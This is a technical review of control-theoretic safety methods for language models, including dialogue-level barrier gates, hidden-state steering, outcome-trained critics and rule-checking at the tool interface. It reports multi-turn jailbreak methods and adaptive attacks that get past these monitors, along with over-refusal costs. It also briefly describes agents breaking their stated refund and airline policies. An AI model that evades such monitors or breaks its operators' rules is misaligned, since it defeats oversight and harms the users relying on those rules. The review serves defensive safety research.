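The theorem applies to the learned dynamics f, which stand in for the language model. Hu and colleagues trained f on conversations with GPT-3.5 and then used it to guard GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Phi-4. One gate that works for so many models is useful, but the models reply differently to the same query, so f cannot describe all of them exactly. Extending the theorem to a real model would require a guaranteed bound on f's error for every query and a margin large enough to absorb that error, and the paper provides neither.

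The proof also assumes that the safety predictor is right. One step of the argument is that a reply is safe if the predictor gives a safe score the higher probability. This is valid only if the predictor never mislabels a harmful reply, which is most of what a certificate should establish.

The assumption about worst queries is strong. Attack programs search for messages that work on their target model, which need not be the messages with the lowest m, and ordinary users' messages are even further from the worst case. The assumption also makes the invariance condition nearly redundant. Because xₖ is f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), the corollary's second inequality is its first inequality applied one turn later. Together they mean that the predictor labels every observed query safe by a margin of η, which an ordinary classifier run on each turn also checks.

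An example conversation in the paper shows the difference between the barrier and the gate. The gate lets five queries through and blocks the sixth, for which m is −0.0002. Since the attacker was able to send that query, the minimum over Q₆ was negative before they sent it. By the paper's definition, the conversation had already left the safe set, although every query so far had passed. The attack failed because the gate refused the sixth query, not because of the theorem.

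Hu and colleagues do not run a verifier over any region of states. In research on vehicles, their network would be called a candidate barrier function, and nobody has tried to certify it.

### How well the dialogue barrier works

The network does considerably better as a tested monitor. The table shows results for GPT-4o on 200 harmful requests under three multi-turn attacks. The last row gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

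| | No gate | Gate, η = 0 | Gate, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| Crescendo success | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| Opposite-day success | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

The gate also blocks many exam questions at the setting that gives the low attack rates in the last column. Hu and colleagues count a blocked question as a wrong answer, so the fall in GPT-4o's MMLU score means that the gate blocked 28% of the questions the model would have got right. For Llama-3-8B, the stricter threshold cut MMLU accuracy from 66.00% to 46.65%. They attribute these drops to the format of the exam questions, which come without a surrounding conversation, unlike the training data. That is plausible, since scores on a test of multi-turn conversation fell much less, from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10 for GPT-4o. Refusals of harmless questions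 that sound dangerous rose only from 0.4% to 2.6%.

Moving the threshold η by a thousandth lowered GPT-4o's MMLU score by 22 percentage points, a surprisingly large effect given that the margin m can range from −1 to nearly 1. More than a fifth of these harmless questions must therefore have margins between 0 and 0.001. The blocked query in the example conversation has nearly the same margin, −0.0002, so m is a poor analogue of a stopping distance.

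Some evidence suggests that the control-theory part of the training helps. With η = 0, adding the invariance loss lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 24.5% to 12.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 38.5% to 13.5% on GPT-3.5, with smaller gains against the other attacks. Why it helps is less clear, since the loss only pushes the predictor towards calling early turns safe. The network also gave some protection against attacks missing from its training data. After training without ActorAttack and Opposite-day, it cut their success rates on Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5% and from 40.5% to 15.0%, respectively.

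A later comparison by another group is less favourable to the dialogue barrier. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) introduce a rival defence in *TRACE* and use the barrier as a baseline, running the released network in front of Llama-3.1-8B on 120 harmful requests and seven attacks.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Success with the dialogue barrier |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
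| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% |

Miah and colleagues used η = 0, which is looser than the setting behind the best published figures. A stricter threshold would probably have stopped more attacks, but also more harmless questions. In both papers, the gate at η = 0 prevented about a fifth of the successes of Crescendo, an attack method that was in the training data. ICON, AMA, FITD, X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks were not in the training data, and the gate's effect against them ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The assumption about worst queries matters in practice because the training data covered some styles of attack and missed others.

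The rival defence reduced the average to 14.5%, but its training data included five of the seven attacks, so the comparison was uneven. *D-Judge* (2026), which also uses the dialogue barrier as a baseline, suggests that blocking individual turns after detecting malicious intent is not enough against multi-turn attacks.

### Steering the hidden state

A gate on queries can only let a message through or refuse it. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, BarrierSteer, that corrects the model while it is writing. The state xₜ is the model's hidden state at its twentieth layer as it processes token t of its reply. For the smallest model tested, this is a list of 1,536 numbers.

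The training data come from nine attack methods applied to 320 harmful requests. A classifier labels each reply as safe or harmful, and every token's hidden state gets that reply's label. This gives about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The harmless opening words of a harmful reply count as unsafe, so the network has to learn early signs of harm, much as Anthropic's output classifier does.

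BarrierSteer uses four networks, b₁ to b₄, and treats a state as safe if all four outputs are at or above zero. The loss trains the networks to meet this criterion on safe states and to give at least one clearly negative output on unsafe ones. As in ordinary monitor training, the loss omits the condition on how the state changes.

That condition comes in when the model writes. Take a single barrier function B first. Let w = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ be the step that the hidden state has just taken. If B(xₜ) is negative, the controller replaces w with the nearest step u that satisfies the barrier condition. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints:

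minimise |u − w|² subject to ∇B(xₜ) · u + αB(xₜ) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇B points in the direction that B rises fastest, so ∇B · u estimates how much the step u changes B. The number α sets the steering strength. The corrected state xₜ₋₁ + u replaces xₜ, and the model continues from this new state.

Solving such a problem by general methods at every token would be slow, but with one constraint the answer is a formula. The allowed steps fill one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest way across it is straight along the gradient:

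u = w + c∇B(xₜ), with c = −(∇B(xₜ) · w + αB(xₜ)) / |∇B(xₜ)|²,

or c = 0 if w already satisfies the constraint.

Suppose the hidden state is a pair of numbers and B is the first of them, so the gradient is (1, 0). The previous state is (1, 0) and the model moves to (−1, 2), where B = −1. The step w is (−2, 2). With α = 0.01, the constraint requires the first component of u to be at least 0.01, so the allowed step nearest to w is (0.01, 2). The corrected state is (1.01, 2), which is on the safe side and has the same second number as the state the model moved to.

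If the previous state was (−3, 0), the step to (−1, 2) is (2, 2), which already satisfies the constraint. The controller therefore leaves the step unchanged, and the state remains unsafe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not reach the safe set.

To handle several networks at once, they merge them into one smooth function,

B(x) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(x)) + … + e^(−κb_K(x))).

B is never larger than the smallest b, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that every b is at least zero. B is close to the smallest b when κ is large and much lower when κ is small.

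The theorem says that if the hidden state moves exactly as the controller chooses, the corrected step satisfies

B(after) ≥ e^(−α) · B(before).

A nonnegative B therefore stays nonnegative, and a negative one moves towards zero, by at least 1% per token at α = 0.01. The result is also local, because the controller measures the slope of B at xₜ but takes its step from xₜ₋₁. For a flat boundary, as in the example, the slope is the same at both points. For the curved boundaries of a five-layer network, the slopes agree only if the two states are close, and the hidden states of consecutive tokens need not be.

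### What steering achieves and costs

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four open models, using 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The static attacks used the nine methods from training. An adaptive attack, not used in training, optimised its prompts against the model with the defence switched on.

| Model | Static, no defence | Static, steered | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, steered | Adaptive, steered with α = 0.01 |
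|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 73.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 19.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 1.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The two "steered" columns without a stated α are the paper's main results. According to the paper's text, they all use α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2 match the α = 0.1 results in its fuller set of experiments. With α = 0.01 throughout, the defence against adaptive attacks is much weaker on those three models, as the last column shows.

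The Gemma result is the most instructive. Static attacks never succeeded against the steered model, so anyone who had seen only those tests would have thought it was secure, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time. Even that figure probably overstates how well steering works. It has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs, and the other six steering strengths gave between 64% and 73%, against 70% with no defence.

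Stronger steering helps on some models but soon degrades their performance on harmless tasks. On Qwen2, raising the steering strength α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 56% to 38%. On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 19.6% to 11.3%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 63% to 10%.

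BarrierSteer is fast, and its corrections seem well aimed. Merging the constraints lets the controller compute a correction in 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP, an earlier method that uses flat boundaries and searches for each correction by gradient descent. Tran and colleagues also used the same trained networks only to trigger cruder corrections, each along a fixed direction. On Gemma, static attacks then succeeded 18.2% or 12.5% of the time, depending on the correction, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer. So the direction computed from the barrier matters, at least against static attacks. None of the baselines simply stops the reply when the networks detect harm, which would have been a useful comparison.

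The evidence for combining barriers is harder to interpret. Tran and colleagues trained 14 networks on Qwen2, one for each category of harm. Individually, the networks reduced the share of harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9%. The paper presents this result as consistent with the theorem.

But the merged result uses κ = 0.01, which makes B negative unless the 14 networks' outputs average at least 264 (ln 14 divided by 0.01). If the outputs are much smaller, which seems likely for networks trained to be just above or below zero, the merged safe set is practically empty and each correction is very large. With κ = 50, where B is close to the smallest of the 14 outputs, harmful replies rise to 7.6%, worse than the average single network. The gain may therefore come mostly from larger corrections. The paper reports no refusal or accuracy figures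 for this experiment, so the effect of these corrections on either is unknown.

### When the controller can move anywhere

BarrierSteer's theorem depends on how the dynamics are modeled. Control theorists usually write a system's motion as a drift, which happens whatever the controller does, plus the effect of the control. Tran and colleagues set the drift to zero and let the control equal the motion, so the hidden state goes wherever the controller sends it.

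Under that assumption, the barrier condition is almost empty. It asks that at every state x there should be some step u with

∇B(x) · u + αB(x) ≥ 0.

If B(x) is at or above zero, u = 0 satisfies the condition. If B(x) is negative and its gradient is not zero, the step u = −αB(x)∇B(x)/|∇B(x)|² makes the left side exactly zero. Every smooth function therefore qualifies, unless its gradient is zero somewhere in its own unsafe region. A network trained to detect mentions of cricket would typically qualify, and so would one with random weights. The theorem would also hold for them, but the steering would keep the hidden state in a set unrelated to harm.

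The cart example has a limit on control that is missing here. The cart's crash detector, B = d, failed as a barrier function only because brakes are limited. If the driver could set the gap and the speed at will, the detector would be a valid barrier function.

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, reach a similar result with much less control. They treat depth in the network as time during a single pass through a language model. The state is the set of vectors for all the tokens in the text. The last vector determines the next word, so they define B as a threshold minus the toxicity score that a classifier gives to that vector. The controller can steer only the first vector, which belongs to an extra token placed before the prompt.

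Steering the first vector moves the last one only indirectly, by changing its velocity through attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence each other. The proof therefore uses a second-order barrier function, which puts conditions on the rate of change of B as well as on B itself. If the matrix that relates a change in the first vector to the resulting change in the last one's velocity is invertible, the controller can push the last vector in any direction. The matrix's determinant is an analytic function of the attention weights and is nonzero for at least one choice of them, so it can be zero only on a set of weights with zero volume.

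Silvestre and colleagues conclude that for almost every choice of weights, any twice-differentiable B qualifies, provided its gradient is nonzero at and beyond the edge of the safe set. They regard these weak assumptions as the strength of the result. In one sense they are, because the controller can in principle enforce whatever set the classifier defines. But if nearly every function qualifies, then qualifying doesn't show whether this particular classifier detects toxic text.

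The result also sets no limit on how hard the controller can push. A real model has a limited number of layers, and normalisation keeps the first vector on a bounded surface at each layer, so its effect on the last vector is bounded too. The paper leaves the controller's design to future work and includes no experiments.

The assumption of free control is close to true for layer 20 itself, because software can overwrite the activations there with any numbers. But the guarantee then covers only the numbers that the controller writes. The later layers turn those numbers into words, and the words help determine the next hidden state. Tran and colleagues answer "No" to the question of whether BarrierSteer gives a worst-case guarantee, and describe their guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers accurately capturing the intended safety property". They add that later layers can still produce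 unsafe text from a hidden state that the networks classify as safe.

The gate on conversations can always refuse, and a refusal is a safe reply, so every state has a safe action and the control version of the barrier condition holds automatically. The difficulty is in recognising which replies are harmful, and in deciding what counts as the state when individually harmless messages are harmful together.

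The barrier condition would become informative again if the controller had realistic limits. The steering experiments suggest that such limits exist, since large corrections ruin a model's ability to do mathematics and make it refuse harmless requests. If the controller could move the hidden state only as far as it can without causing this damage, it could not prevent harm from some states, just as it cannot save the cart at d = 3 and v = 5. A valid B would have to be negative at those states even though no harmful word had yet appeared. Finding such a B would require a transition model of how the hidden state moves when the controller cannot fully override it. Tran and colleagues deliberately avoid learning one, and the one that Hu and colleagues learn for conversations has no guaranteed error bound.

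## The view that a critic trained on consequences is the closer match

The dialogue barrier and BarrierSteer both learn what is unsafe from labels on text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that text is the wrong source of labels for an AI agent. An agent's actions change the world step by step, and harm may come long after the step that made it unavoidable. A monitor should therefore be a critic, meaning a model that learns from what happened after an action, such as a crash or an overspent budget, and predicts such outcomes in time to prevent them.

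The safety value function from control theory does perfectly what a critic trained on consequences is meant to do, and it is also a barrier function. This makes the case for using the barrier method stronger for critics than for classifiers. But the theorem that it is a barrier function applies to the exact function, not to the approximation that training produces.

### The safety value function

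The definition starts from a failure margin ℓ(x), which measures how far state x is from failure and is negative once the system has failed. For a car, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, Pandya and colleagues use the budget minus the total in the cart. The margin depends on the state of the world, not on what the agent has written about it.

A path is safe if its worst margin, the lowest value of ℓ along the way, is at least zero. The safety value function V gives the best worst margin that any choice of actions can achieve:

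V(x) = maximum over all action sequences of [minimum of ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), ℓ(x₂), …], starting from x₀ = x.

Computing this directly would mean searching over infinite sequences. To avoid that, split the path into the present state and the rest. No action can change the present margin ℓ(x). After action u, the system is in state f(x, u), and the best worst margin from there on is V(f(x, u)). The worst margin of the whole path is the smaller of the two, and the best action makes the second as large as possible:

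V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), maximum over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

For the cart, let ℓ be the gap d. The gap never grows, so the worst margin is the final one, and braking at every step makes that margin as large as possible. This gives V = d − v(v−1)/2, the barrier function derived from the stopping distance. At d = 3 and v = 5, braking, coasting and accelerating lead to states where V is −7, −12 and −18, so the equation gives V = min{3, −7} = −7.

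The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the system can stay safe. If V(x) ≥ 0, the equation implies that ℓ(x) ≥ 0, so the system has not failed, and that some action leads to a state where V is no lower. The system can therefore stay in the set forever. If the system can also stay inside another set that contains no failed states, then from each state in that set there is a path on which ℓ never drops below zero. V is therefore at least zero at each of those states, so that set lies inside the first one. From any state outside the largest set, every sequence of actions leads to failure.

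Other valid barrier functions may describe smaller sets. A gate built on one of those is safe but blocks some actions from which the system could have recovered.

### Why refusing is not always safe

Pandya and colleagues build all three parts of a safety filter from one function, Q(x, u), which is the best worst-case margin the system can achieve after taking action u. The monitor is the sign of Q. The fallback policy takes the action with the highest Q. The intervention rule lets the agent's own action through if its Q is positive and otherwise substitutes the fallback policy's action.

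Most gates for language models can only fall back on refusal, which is valid only in states where doing nothing keeps V at or above zero. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon leaves the world as it was, but in the cart example refusing means coasting, and a moving cart that only coasts will hit the wall. Software agents can face the same problem, since one that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or undone the work.

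A fallback can also be a small correction. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a forerunner of this work, describes a hypothetical assistant whose instructions could lead a user to put the wrong bowl in a microwave. The filter changes the sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

With an exact Q, the filter leaves the agent alone until the last step at which recovery is still possible, but waiting that long leaves no room for error when Q is learned. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three practical requirements for a safe switch: good grounds for believing that the system can recover from its present state, enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching, and a feasible corrective action.

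### Driving from a text description

ReGuard, the guardrail of Pandya and colleagues, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a numerical signal. The signal here is the failure margin instead of a reward. The training treats the model's scores for possible next tokens as Q-values, so the same network serves as monitor and fallback. To keep the text coherent, the network can choose only tokens to which the original model assigns high probability.

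In the main experiment, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles towards a goal. At each step the model reads a text description of the car's position, heading and distances to obstacles, and chooses to steer left, go straight or steer right. The table shows how each system did when it drove the whole way.

| Driver | Source of training signal | Reached goal safely | Failed |
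|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged (sees exact state) | outcomes | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic-Privileged | the privileged driver's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic-Realistic | a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | none for this task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | none for this task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The last two rows are weak evidence about current models, because the GPT models are old by now and GPT-5 was allowed very little reasoning. The comparison between the two "myopic" drivers is more useful. Both learned by the same method to choose actions that scored well, but their scores came from different sources. The driver trained on scores based on the privileged driver's knowledge of outcomes succeeded 81.9% of the time, while the one trained on a language model's judgments of whether each action would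 keep the car safe succeeded 44.4% of the time.

ReGuard's monitor agrees closely with the privileged monitor, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99. But Pandya and colleagues also checked what happened when ReGuard approved an action and its own fallback then took over. The monitor had flagged only 56% of the actions after which the fallback failed. Because it overestimated how well its fallback could recover, it had approved the other 44%, which are the cases that matter for a proof.

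A second experiment used ReGuard to guard three Llama models of increasing size. ReGuard intervened only when its monitor predicted failure. The main baseline was LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that Pandya and colleagues retrained to predict whether the next state would be a crash. The simulation stopped when LlamaGuard raised an alarm. This gave the lowest failure rate, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail, and a real car would have kept moving after the alarm. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

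Pandya and colleagues then gave LlamaGuard a fallback, the Myopic-Privileged driver, which had driven well on its own. Success barely improved because the alarms came too late. The same failure occurs in the cart example if a gate blocks only actions that would crash the cart in the next step. The driver starts at d = 12 and v = 4 and keeps coasting, and the gate allows the gap to shrink to 8, 4 and then 0. It then blocks the next coast and brakes, but the cart still goes 3 units into the wall. Even the best possible fallback fails here, because the monitor hands over control when V is already −6.

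### Shopping carts and a backseat driver

In the shopping experiment, an agent in a simulated web shop has to get a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. It can remove at most five items, so removing a cheap one may make the task impossible. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The unmodified Llama models succeeded from four or five. A difference of two or three carts is too small to show much. The paper's example cart starts over budget, so its worst margin is negative from the outset. The experiment measures recovery by a deadline, which is a slightly different problem from never entering the unsafe set.

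In the third experiment, the AI only gave advice, and another language model played the human driver. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps when the driver had no special personality and in 72% when the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent.

| Simulated driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failure alone | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
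| Responds only to urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

The prompt told ReGuard the correct steering action at each step, so the test of its advice measured how well it persuaded the driver. Even so, the urgent driver failed in more than half of the runs. A fallback that someone else has to carry out is much weaker than a brake the system applies itself. When both models advised at every step, the result rose only from 82.4% with the original Llama model to 84.9% with ReGuard for the first driver, and from 42.9% to 53.3% for the second.

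Evidence from software agents is more mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails that use a language model to forecast an action's consequences and block the action if the forecast is bad. On digital office tasks, the guardrails raised all four agents' scores for following safety rules by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, three of the four agents completed fewer tasks safely with the guardrails. The guardrails used about six times as many tokens on the office tasks and three times as many on the household tasks.

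Zhao and colleagues also inverted the forecasts for one agent. Its safety score rose from 85.1 with the real forecasts to 90.1, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7, and an agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break rules. In separate tests, several models missed many more risks when they had to forecast beyond the next action. These guardrails rely on prompting and have no critic trained on outcomes, so the results don't count directly against ReGuard's method. But they suggest that consequences are hard to foresee in the software environments where most agents work.

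### Value functions as barrier functions

By construction, the exact V satisfies all but one of the conditions in the control version of the barrier conditions. The recursive equation makes V at most ℓ, so V is negative in every failed state. It also makes V(x) at most the highest V among the possible next states, so some action always keeps V from falling. The remaining condition is that V is at least zero wherever the system can start, which depends on where people deploy the system.

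Wang and colleagues describe gates that use this link without a transition model, so the gates can run on systems whose dynamics nobody has modeled. Each gate compares Q(x, u) with a limit that depends on V(x), and both numbers come from the trained critic. However, the theorem behind the gates assumes that the values of Q and V are exact.

Reinforcement learning has trouble even aiming at the exact V, because the recursive equation has other solutions. If ℓ never falls below −100, for instance, the constant function −100 satisfies it everywhere. The usual remedy is a discount factor λ, slightly below 1:

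V(x) = (1 − λ)ℓ(x) + λ · min{ ℓ(x), maximum over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

This version has a single solution, which repeated updates approach. However, *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the discounted solution includes too many states in its safe set. Consider a cart with d = 35 and v = 9. It needs 36 units to stop, so it will crash. With λ = 0.99, the value that Pandya and colleagues used, the discounted V is about +0.18, because the comfortable margins of the first few steps outweigh a small crash eight steps later. So even perfect training on this equation would produce an invalid barrier function for the cart.

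Discounting has a more constructive role in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023), where the constant that limits how fast a barrier function may fall acts as the discount factor of a matching value function.

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) connects value functions to barrier functions using an ordinary reward. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives, and the episode ends when it fails. With discount factor λ, a state from which the agent can survive forever has value 1/(1 − λ). A state from which it must fail within H steps has value at most (1 − λᴴ)/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.99 and H = 10, these values are 100 and about 9.6, so subtracting any threshold between them from the value function gives a barrier function.

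The gap also leaves room for error. Tan and colleagues prove that a learned value function still works, with a suitable threshold, if its error in every state is less than

λᴴ / (2(1 − λ)),

which is about 45 in this example. They call the bound very permissive, and for H = 10 it is. But if a mistake can take 1,000 steps to cause harm, the permitted error falls to about 0.002 on the same scale of 0 to 100. Delayed consequences are the reason for wanting a critic in the first place, and this result becomes much harder to use when they are long delayed.

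Good performance does not establish such a bound. One agent trained on a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, averaged 493 out of a possible 500, but its value function met the barrier conditions in only 48% of sampled states. Better training methods raised that share, but even the best resulting gate did not prevent every failure. Tan and colleagues note that their samples provide only statistical evidence, and that a proof is impossible if the dynamics are a complete black box.

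### What a verifier would have to check

A verifier does not have to show that a learned value function V̂ is accurate. Yang and colleagues consider that almost impossible for a neural network, since it would have to satisfy an equation exactly. They check something weaker that is still enough for safety. With the sign converted, and with π(x) as the action that the fallback takes in state x, the condition is:

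if V̂(x) ≥ 0, then min{ ℓ(x), V̂(f(x, π(x))) } ≥ 0, for every state x in the region.

These are the barrier conditions on unsafe states and on invariance, with the fallback choosing every action.

A critic such as ReGuard scores actions before anyone has seen the next state, so its version of the condition has to cover actions too. Write Q̂ for the learned score and x′ for f(x, u). For every state x and action u, it requires:

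if Q̂(x, u) ≥ 0, then min{ ℓ(x′), maximum over u′ of Q̂(x′, u′) } ≥ 0.

Every action that the gate allows must lead to a state that has not failed and from which the gate allows at least one further action. If the fallback always takes the highest-scoring action, safety follows by induction from any unfailed state that has an allowed action. Conversely, if the monitor approves an action and the fallback then crashes, some step must have violated the condition. ReGuard's approved failures therefore almost certainly contain counterexamples, so ReGuard would not pass the check.

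A limit on the error in every state is useful but may not be enough. If V̂ is within ε of V everywhere, then every state with V̂ ≥ ε is recoverable. But a fallback that follows V̂ can choose an action up to 2ε worse than the best one at every step, until the system has drifted out of the safe set. The survival reward of Tan and colleagues avoids this because it creates a gap between the values of safe and doomed states, which a value function based on distance to failure lacks.

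In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) show how to prove a limit on a network's error. Their solver searches for any state and time at which the network violates the continuous-time version of the recursive equation by more than a set amount, and they retrain the network near the counterexamples. The resulting limit grows in proportion to the time ahead, so it covers only a fixed period. Their worked example has two variables, position and velocity.

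Besides the failure margin and the fallback, all these checks need a transition model that is exact or has guaranteed error bounds, as any barrier proof does. Yang and colleagues verified value functions under these conditions for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, though checking a fairly small network with four variables could take more than two hours. For one task, a robot dog, they had no formula for the motion, so they trained a network to approximate it, and the proof applies to this approximation.

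The driving simulator of Pandya and colleagues easily meets the requirement because it describes the car with three numbers and its motion with a short formula. A model of the web shop would have to cover the shop's code and anything that can change its prices or stock. A model for the backseat driver would have to bound how a person might react to any sentence.

Because the monitor reads the world through text, it gives two states the same score if they produce the same description, so an action it approves must also be safe in both. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this in principle but treat each description as if it identified one state. Their general equation also averages V over possible next observations, but random systems need a different kind of bound. An action with an even chance of leading to V = 10 or V = −2 has an average of 4, so it can pass even though half of the outcomes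 are doomed.

### Training in simulation

One objection to this approach is that success in a simulator proves nothing about deployment. Pandya and colleagues concede part of this, writing that their method needs simulators with reliable outcome signals, which many agent tasks lack. A critic can only learn about consequences that the simulator produces. If a simulated shop never charges twice for one order, training gives the critic no signal to avoid actions that cause double charges. Even if the critic were verified, the proof would hold only under the simulator's rules, just as the cart's proof holds only on a dry floor.

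The best reply is that text labels don't prove anything about deployment either, and that outcome labels did much better when Pandya and colleagues compared the two. This is a good reason to train on outcomes when reliable ones are available. But the comparison covered only one simulated task, and the language model that supplied the text-based scores was probably a poor judge of steering. A judge would do better on harms that are visible in the text. For instructions on making a weapon, there may be no usable simulator, because the harm depends on what a stranger does months later. The case for critics is strongest where software can measure the outcome soon after the action, as it can with a distance or an account balance.

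## The view that proofs belong at the tool interface

Some researchers don't try to prove anything about the learned monitor, because if software can read a value such as an account balance, a programmer can write a rule about it without training a critic. An AI agent acts on the world by calling tools, and each call is a short structured record of the tool's name and arguments. A small, explicit program can sit between the agent and its tools and check every call against written rules. The proof covers only what this program lets through, not the behavior of the agent or any harm monitor.

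Many tools have no such check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes standard tests in which customer-service tools carry out any well-formed request, such as cancelling a reservation that policy makes non-refundable. The policy exists only as text in the agent's instructions, and no error appears when the agent breaks it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that, on airline tasks of this kind, GPT-4o broke at least one checkable rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in at least 20%. Newer models probably do better, but a company that must prevent even one database leak needs to rule some actions out entirely.

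### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a property of a system's state that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves. By induction, it is true in every state the system reaches. If B is a barrier certificate for a system that moves in steps, then B ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant.

Suppose an agent makes payments from an account that holds $1,000. The balance must never fall below $300, and a standing order will withdraw $500 next week. The agent proposes to pay $400. A check of the current balance would allow this because $600 would remain, but the standing order would then reduce the balance to $100.

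The owner cares about the property "the balance is at least $300", but that property is not inductive. With $600 in the account and the standing order still to come, it is true now and will be false next week. The cart's crash detector had the same fault. The remedy is a stronger property that also counts money already promised:

B = balance − committed payments − 300.

At the start, B = 1,000 − 500 − 300 = 200. Paying $400 would take B to −200, so the gate blocks the payment. The gate would allow any payment up to $200.

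To prove that B stays at or above zero, go through everything that can change the account:

- A payment of p dollars lowers the balance by p, and B with it. The gate allows the payment only if B is at least p.
- A new standing order for p dollars raises the committed payments by p, which also lowers B by p. The gate applies the same test.
- When a committed payment leaves the account, the balance and the committed payments fall by the same amount, so B does not change.
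- A deposit or a cancelled standing order raises B.

Committed payments are never negative, so B ≥ 0 implies a balance of at least $300. The proof covers every amount and every order of events. It is also much easier than a proof about a neural barrier function, where the verifier has to cover a whole region of states in advance. Here the gate only computes B for the one state the proposed call would produce, and the advance proof only has to cover events the gate can't block.

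The proof covers only what is on the list. Suppose the bank charges a $250 fee that the list leaves out. B falls from 200 to −50, and once the standing order runs, the account holds $250, even though the agent has made no forbidden payment. A designer who knows about the fee could subtract another $250 in the formula, but then B is −50 before the agent has done anything, and the condition on starting states fails. The floor can't be guaranteed unless the owner adds $50 or the agent can cancel the standing order.

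Some rules concern the order of actions, so the state has to include the history. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use the invariant "the calls so far break no rule". Before each call, a solver checks that adding it to the history would not break a rule. One rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions and still tried to refund a credit-card purchase to a customer's PayPal account. Across their tests, the solver raised the share of that model's runs that followed every rule from 77.4% to 100%, and the share that also completed the task from 71.8% to 75.2%.

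### Certificates for actions and trajectories

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, attaches a machine-checked proof to each action. The proofs are in Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. An action certificate contains:

1. the action and its arguments;
2. the state before the action and the state after it;
3. a precondition on the first state, with a proof that it holds;
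4. a postcondition relating the two states, with a proof that it holds;
5. a proof that executing the action in the first state gives the second.

For a deletion, the precondition might require that the file is inside the agent's working folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old. The postcondition might be that this file is gone and every other file is unchanged.

A trajectory certificate is a list of action certificates in which each step starts from the state where the previous step ended, so a later step can't rely on something an earlier step has undone. Koomullil proves in Lean that every step of a valid trajectory is safe, meaning that it meets its own conditions. The theorem needs no axioms, but it is nearly immediate because each certificate already contains the proofs for its step. Lean is mainly useful here for rejecting certificates with false or missing proofs.

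Preconditions do not automatically account for later events. If the precondition for a payment is "at least $300 will remain", the $400 payment gets a valid certificate, and the problem appears only when the standing order runs. The preconditions therefore have to include something like B. Koomullil names spending limits as one of five kinds of invariant to build into them, along with limits on data leaks, bans on certain tools, consistency with the agent's task, and complete logging.

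A person still has to write the conditions, and Lean cannot check whether they capture what makes a deletion safe. The model of the state must also match the real file system. In other parts of the framework, a proof may depend on a learned or human judgement, such as whether a document supports a claim. Koomullil declares each such judgement as a named assumption, so an auditor can list every unproved assumption that a certificate depends on.

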